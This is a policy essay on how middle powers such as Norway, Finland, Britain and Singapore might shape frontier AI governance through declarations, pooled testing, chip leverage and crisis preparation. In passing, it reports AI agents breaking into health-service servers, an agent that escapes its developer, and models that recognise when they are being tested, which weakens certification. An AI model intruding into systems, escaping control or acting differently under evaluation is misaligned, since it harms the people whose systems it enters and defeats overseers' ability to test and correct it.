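A worldwide agreement would suit dependent countries better, but Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme" when Andy Burnham called for a single set of global principles in September, Business Standard reported. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the EU hopes that a weakened president will make a deal easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees a chance to work with Congress but expects it to take time. Trump still has his export powers, and Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to remove them.

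### What dependence means in practice

Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout June, so the disruption was less serious than losing every model would have been. A hospital might have noticed little if its software could switch to an older model, but it would have lost the tool overnight if its supplier had built everything on Fable 5. It might not even have known which model it was using, because many products reach a model through a supplier's software and move to the newest version automatically. National Law Review advised American companies to look for such hidden connections, and health ministries abroad have at least as much reason to do so.

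A government can write much of this into its contracts by requiring suppliers to name the models they use, keep a second one ready and test switching to it once a year. The second model should come from another developer, ideally in another country. An open-weight model run on local computers is the most secure against an export order, because the US government cannot turn it off, but it may be less capable and have weaker safeguards.

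This works reasonably well for summarising patient notes but badly for defending a power grid, where a government wants the best available model because an older one misses the flaws that matter most.

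## Can middle powers gain influence by acting together?

A careful contract can limit the harm to a health ministry from losing access to an American model, but it gives the ministry no influence over how OpenAI tests its next one. In the autumn of 2026, several governments tried to gain that influence together. They produced a lot of text, but most of the countries with real bargaining power did not join the largest effort.

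### The September call

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page declaration. The text, published as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
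2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

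Twenty-two people signed the call at launch, representing twenty countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova. The others are Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and Kazakhstan. PYMNTS reported that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call by 30 October, but did not name the new endorsers.

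The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at launch, as The Jakarta Post reported in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). South Korea and Brazil did not sign then either.

The Jakarta Post wrote that the leaders had urged "binding" measures, which goes further than the text of the call. The word "mandatory" appears only in the demand addressed to companies, and a company cannot impose a legal duty on itself. The signatories did not promise to legislate such a duty at home. As the Hindustan Times (2026) noted, the call also specifies no thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime, so governments would still have to negotiate these.

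Two governments have since moved towards what the call asks for, but neither case is good evidence that the call worked. Australia signed it and announced a frontier AI law seven weeks later, but the break-in at its Medicare portal is a better explanation for the announcement. Japan, which was outside the original group, proposed compulsory incident reports in November, but its draft used American state laws as reference points.

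### Why Britain did not sign

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent" from the declaration. The British government has given no public reason for its absence. The declaration's content can't have been the main obstacle, since ministers support independent testing and were already considering incident reporting.

Andy Burnham presented his own plan to the General Assembly the next day. He said Britain would act as an "honest broker" and use its G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Signing one side's declaration would have made Britain less convincing in that role. In the same speech he announced a partnership with the United States that will use AI to defend critical infrastructure (Diena.lt's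 *Andy Burnhamas*). His officials also needed American goodwill to keep AISI's access to new models. Britain probably stayed out partly to protect its relationship with Washington, but this is a guess, and Canada signed even though it depends on the United States at least as much.

Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins (2026) had given the opposite advice a month earlier in *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*. They wanted Britain to be a "strategic middle power" that builds coalitions of willing countries, including through the G20. They argued that it should not give up policies it wants just to appease the United States, because the previous government had found that caution did not fully protect it from retaliation. Their main example is the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, which was supposed to bring American technology investment to Britain but is now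 essentially frozen because Washington objects to Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

### The G20 plan

Burnham wants other governments to adopt rules on transparency and access to models. He also wants technology companies to sign up, which the Associated Press considers even harder in a report published by Mint, *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded*. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, he bases his case for Britain as the convener on its alliance with the US, its ties with the EU, its work with China, India and Brazil, its seat on the Security Council, and its membership of the Commonwealth and a Pacific trade pact.

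A G20 agreement would cover nearly every frontier developer, which is a great advantage over the Norwegian and Finnish initiative. The G20's members include the United States, China, Japan, India, France, South Korea and Brazil, whereas only five of the twenty countries that launched the September call belong to the G20 in their own right (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye).

The disadvantage is that the G20 works by consensus, so any member can block any sentence. Hours before Burnham spoke, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, and again called concerns about it a "hoax". India got American and Chinese support for its summit text in February by leaving out the word "risk". Burnham could win agreement in the same way when the leaders meet in Manchester, but the resulting single set of principles would contain very little.

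A modest agreement might still be worth having. If all G20 members promised only to tell each other about serious incidents, including those during testing, the Australian government would not have to depend on an email to a general inbox. This promise would not restrict anyone's models, so the United States could accept it more easily than a testing requirement.

### Other coalitions

Canada has argued for coalitions all year. According to ECFR, Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that middle powers should work together, or larger powers would crush them through coercion. In London in October, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for like-minded countries to build technology together as well as govern it.

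France held its own meeting. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), published on 9 November, refers to the September call as part of the groundwork. Its first commitment is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, based on existing frameworks. Companies could sign this one, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral did so and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked means of enforcement. That criticism is fair, although a working shutdown mechanism would have been useful in July.

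Three days later Britain signed a statement with Norway, one of the two countries behind the call that Britain had not joined. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two will explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, defence and international governance. The most useful part is a plan for AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, to share good practice on testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement creates no rights or obligations, but it could give Norwegian officials a better understanding of frontier models fairly quickly, which a declaration with twenty signatories cannot do.

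The United States also leads a coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It brings together countries important to the supply of chips, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as cooperation based on shared interests in supply chains and economic advantage instead of shared democratic values. This fits the preference American diplomats had already expressed at the UN in 2025 for coalitions and standards the United States can help shape, as reported in Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Membership may give a middle power more secure access to technology, but several countries with the most bargaining power have brought it into a coalition led by the country they might want to bargain with.

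### Selling access to a combined market

The logic of LaForge and Orr's proposal, to make access to combined markets conditional on testing and audits, is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that meeting the group's rules costs a developer $1 billion a year, mostly through later launches, and that each of ten countries brings it $300 million in annual profit. The developer complies if

*n* × $0.3 billion > $1 billion

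where *n* is the number of countries that insist on the rules. One country alone would simply lose the model. Ten together are worth $3 billion, so the developer would comply, and it would still comply if six of them dropped out.

Because the group would probably survive without any one member, each government is tempted to leave, take the new model three months early and rely on the others to keep to the agreement. If seven of the ten do this, the group fails. The EU avoids the problem because the AI Act binds all its members, so Ireland cannot offer OpenAI an exemption. A looser group of countries on several continents would need a treaty, or at least a law in each country that ministers can't waive in return for a favour from a company.

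At best, the developer would build the required tests into its normal process, and users everywhere would benefit. At worst, the American government would tell the company not to cooperate, as it reportedly did with AISI in September, and the group would have to choose between keeping its rules and having access to the model. PYMNTS' summary of the proposal acknowledges that agreement will be difficult and cites nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents. Climate policy is a discouraging precedent because countries have struggled for decades with the same temptation to let others bear the cost.

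### Chips and the machines that make them

A few middle powers supply things that American developers cannot easily get elsewhere. Chatham House gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses such machines to make the chips. In principle, these suppliers' governments could slow exports or attach conditions to them. That would affect the training of AI models, which foreign rules on market access mostly don't.

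The most developed proposal for middle powers to act together is a bargain that Forethought calls "chips for frontier access". Allies would keep supplying chips to the United States, which would keep giving them access to its best models. Such a deal would have been valuable during the American export order of June 2026.

The United States could break the deal once its AI had made it less dependent on allies. Forethought discusses a drastic remedy for a much later stage, giving allies kill switches that could destroy American data centres if access stopped. No American government is likely to agree to that, and if the bargain needs such a guarantee, it is not very secure.

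Taiwan relies on American support against China, so it is badly placed to threaten Washington. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in where they go. A country that stopped supplying the industry would also hurt its own largest companies first and give every customer a reason to find another supplier. A threat to cut off supplies is probably most useful if nobody carries it out, and for a simple demand like keeping access to models. It is poorly suited to obtaining something as detailed as an audit rule.

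### Checking the rivals' claims

The United States and China might one day agree to limit some kinds of AI, such as agents that attack power grids, but each would suspect the other of cheating. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that this distrust creates an opportunity for "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with technical skill and good enough relations with both sides. Its case studies are South Korea, Singapore and India.

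She argues that even full access to a large model's weights may not show why it behaves as it does, so regulators rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure. Drug regulators similarly approve drugs on the basis of trials without always knowing exactly how the drugs work. In her view, whoever runs a trusted procedure gains authority, and two rivals that can't trust each other's certificates might both trust Singapore's. In the meantime, these states gain more freedom to act by delaying commitments, siding with each power only on some questions and translating between their rules.

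Nuclear arms control offers a good precedent. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international group of scientists to work out how to detect underground tests, and the group's experiments became the basis of the monitoring system for the test-ban treaty two decades later. But a seismometer in Sweden can detect an explosion without anybody's permission, while an AI evaluator needs access to the model. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders its confidential weights and training processes, and the Americans reportedly withheld models even from Britain.

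The opacity in Tran's first step is also a problem for the broker, because Singapore could certify a model honestly and still be wrong if nobody can fully explain how models work and some recognise when they are being tested. The two powers have also preferred to talk directly so far, as their officials did on 20 September when they discussed a channel for AI concerns. Tran's idea may become important if they reach an agreement worth verifying, but any country that wants to be the broker would have to build the laboratories before then.

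### Testing models together

Pooling evaluation is less ambitious, and governments could start immediately. If twenty countries each paid £5 million a year, they would have £100 million, about 50% more than the usual figure for AISI's budget. No member could hire a comparable team on its own for £5 million. A joint team could also spare developers twenty separate requests and give every member the same evidence. LaForge and Orr propose shared test facilities and a common system for monitoring incidents, which is close to the September call's second demand.

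When Singapore's prime minister signed the call, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, likewise said that international cooperation must be backed by practical work, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just suggested that developers give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. A team pooled from several countries could ask for some of those evaluator positions, which a small country could hardly fill alone.

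A larger budget does not guarantee access to a developer's models, though, and the September dispute showed that even the best-funded institute can lose it. Adding members also adds people who might leak information. The American government would probably share a dangerous result more readily with Britain alone than with a body that includes Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. A smaller group could solve that problem, but it would leave out the countries that most need help. Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties because nobody has to grant access, so a pooled team could usefully begin with them.

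### Building models together

ECFR proposes a club in which the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, India and others would develop models together. Members would fund research into alternatives to current methods, hoping for a breakthrough that makes frontier AI cheaper to develop. They would also share computers. A country outside the EU could use the EU's planned AI gigafactories if it paid a reasonable contribution and shared its own computers in return. The club could later offer its systems to poorer countries, which often have to choose between American and Chinese ones.

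The proposal starts with development because most middle powers, ECFR argues, are not interested in regulating together and care more about innovation. ECFR made that claim before the summer's break-ins, and it looks too strong now, but an offer of research money is still more attractive than a set of duties.

The obvious objection is scale, since the whole gigafactory programme is worth only a small fraction of what the largest American companies spend in a year. Supporters often point to Airbus, the European aircraft maker that caught up with American rivals, but an AI model stays competitive for perhaps a year, compared with decades for an aircraft. Brookings supports a collective effort but wants it to remain modest, with enough capacity to preserve choice and bargaining power.

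The idea works better for that more modest goal. A shared model a year behind the frontier would not defend a power grid very well, but it could run a tax office, and no foreign government could switch it off. Fewer ministries would then fear an American threat to withdraw access. The effect on safety is mixed, because the club would also add another developer to the AI race, and its members would have to regulate a company they own.

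### The missing countries

Comparing these five kinds of leverage with the list of names on the September call exposes a problem.

| Source of leverage | Countries with the most of it | On the call at launch | Not on it at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined markets | The EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil | European Commission, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands | India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, France |
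| Chips and equipment | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea | The Netherlands, Germany | Taiwan, Japan, South Korea |
| Trust of both rivals | Singapore, South Korea, India (Tran's cases) | Singapore | South Korea, India |
| Evaluation | Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Britain |
| Model development | South Korea, France, Canada | Canada | South Korea, France |

South Korea appears in four of the five rows but did not sign the declaration at launch. Taiwan's absence was expected, since the text was addressed to UN members and Taiwan is not one. Some of the other missing countries may have endorsed it later, and a country can cooperate on testing without signing a declaration. Still, Norway and Finland gathered the governments that were willing, and a developer or the White House could ignore most of them with little consequence. The EU is the large exception, but it already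 had binding rules.

### Leicht's case against seeking leverage

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks the whole search for leverage is a mistake. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* is addressed to campaigners and funders who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, but its argument applies to governments too. The argument has three premises.

**Middle powers cannot realistically influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI.** His main example is the EU. He concedes that the safety chapter of its code of practice is well made, but expects developers to ask the US government for help as soon as a rule becomes seriously burdensome. The UN has no power over an issue when a major state objects. He adds that rules with effects abroad spread best when mid-level officials negotiate them quietly, and that AI has become far too prominent for that.

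Trying to gain international influence does harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss a sensible safety rule as a European import. At home, campaigners appear to be asking their country to use its scarce bargaining power on a global mission when its own economy needs help, so they lose credibility on other questions where politicians might have listened.

Safe deployment at home is a better goal. Criminals may attack rich middle powers early, because their people have money and their governments are unprepared. Workers could lose their income to American companies that their own governments can't tax, and sudden shifts in military power could start wars. A government can act on all of these risks without permission from Washington. Leicht adds that countries that became strong this way might still influence development later.

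Others share parts of this view. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada should concentrate on useful applications in farming, shipbuilding and healthcare, with safety built in. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* takes the opposite position, arguing that the superpowers have chosen self-interest, so it now falls to middle powers, together with Silicon Valley, to build international safety frameworks. They may be the only ones left to do this work, but that doesn't show that they can do it.

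### How the argument looks after 2026

Events supported the first premise on the largest questions. The United States barred foreign access to two models in June, interrupted British testing in September and rejected international supervision at the UN. No middle power prevented or reversed any of these decisions through threats, although weeks of talks did help Britain. The chip controls on Singapore in November also showed that the United States has more leverage.

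Leicht's argument has held up less well for smaller requests. He treats influence mostly as the power to change how AI is developed, but a country may only want to be told when an AI agent has broken into its servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report such cases, and the European Commission has already sent questions to both companies. These requests place little burden on the companies, so they don't yet test his prediction about burdensome rules. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would test it.

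Leicht's point about timing also needs correcting. Public attention produced mainly resistance in Washington, as he expected, but in Canberra it turned a shelved policy into a promised law within about two months. Voters who read that a foreign company's agent got into the health service's computers do not necessarily see regulation as charity towards the rest of the world.

There is little evidence for the second premise. None of the countries that signed the September call seems to have suffered for it. Singapore faced new chip rules eight weeks later, but no public evidence links them to the call. The frozen technology deal with Britain gives Leicht some support, because tax and online safety rules clearly annoyed Washington, though Britain had no frontier AI law. His worry about campaigners' reputations may be well founded, but a government that wants incident reports for its own hospitals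 is pursuing an ordinary national interest.

It is hard to dispute that the work listed in the third premise is useful. Britain's search for flaws in its departments' software is the sort of work Leicht recommends, and it protects people with or without a treaty. It is less clear that this work competes with international cooperation. A hospital can't prepare for an attack by a new model without knowing what the model can do, and the developers and their testers have most of that information. Officials who understand such risks well enough to protect a hospital will also negotiate better in Geneva.

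Small governments do face this trade-off, though. Norway has a limited number of people who understand frontier models, and the time they spend on declarations leaves less for work on the electricity grid. Of the year's joint efforts, the exchange between AISI and AI Norway probably meets Leicht's objection best, because it should improve Norway's defences even if no developer changes anything.

### Will it take a crisis?

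Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, were pessimistic for different reasons. They argued that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty, that international bodies lack the necessary skills and powers, that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, and that private funding far exceeds public budgets. They estimated that a major laboratory spends more in a week than the £100 million Britain first committed to AISI over two years. They thought that better summits would fix none of these problems and that rapid progress might become possible only after a disaster.

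A crisis can help because it shortens the time for decisions and makes blocking them embarrassing. The financial crash of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. The closest parallel is the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The Soviet Union said little at first while radioactive material drifted over its neighbours. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

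The paper acknowledges that many crises change nothing, and that the world's response to COVID-19 was disjointed despite millions of deaths. Most of its examples are cases where something did change, so they can't show how likely change is. According to the paper, much depends on whether people see the event as a shared threat, whether anyone has the accepted authority to act, whether institutions for cooperation exist, and whether the main players' interests align.

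The summer of 2026 was a small test of this theory. The agents' break-ins caused alarm but apparently killed nobody. Australia, Japan and Britain moved towards new laws, twenty countries signed a declaration, and the United States and China talked about a channel, but no binding international agreement followed. This is roughly what the theory would predict for a moderate shock, although a theory that predicts major change only after major crises is hard to disprove.

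The American export order showed that governments can also act quickly and badly. Wilkinson and colleagues predict that countries that have not prepared will have policy imposed on them, as happened in June.

### What to prepare beforehand

The paper recommends several preparations:

- draft treaties in separate modules, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, that diplomats can take off the shelf
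- a formal crisis role for safety institutes, with money for it and conditions set in advance for when emergency powers begin
- technical tools such as shutdown procedures, circuit breakers and ways to distribute a fix quickly
- plans for explaining a crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party
- back-channels between governments and between experts, similar to the Cold War hotlines
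- better ways for companies to share what they know with governments

Middle powers can do much of this without the superpowers. They could write a notification treaty modelled on the one for nuclear accidents and sign it among themselves. However, a government usually knows when one of its reactors has failed, while it may not know that a company's AI agent has escaped. The treaty would therefore achieve little until each member had a law requiring developers to report escapes to its government. Australia's planned reporting duty could meet that need at home, and an agreement with its partners could provide for notification between governments.

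Shutdown tools are harder, since usually only the developer or the owner of the computers can stop an agent. Given the promise in the Paris Call, governments could ask the four companies to demonstrate their shutdown mechanisms in a joint exercise.

### The proposed international institution

The September call's third demand would place these preparations in a permanent institution, an idea UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed. The UN already has its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can carry out inspections. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported.

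Some of the three functions in the call are much harder than others. Willing countries could set standards now, and much of that work is under way elsewhere. Verification would need access to models and data centres, mainly in the United States and China, so it has to wait until those two governments agree to it. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, considers binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current climate, according to Tech Policy Press.

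Convening states when a model crosses a threshold lies somewhere in between. It requires an agreed threshold and someone able to determine that a model has crossed it. If members had chosen the completion of a long simulated network attack as the threshold, AISI's tests of Mythos Preview would have triggered a meeting in April 2026, two months before the export order and three months before the break-ins became public. The meeting could not have stopped the order or the break-ins. But members could have agreed whom a developer should call, told their hospitals what to patch, and jointly asked Washington, before the order, to preserve their defenders' access to the model.
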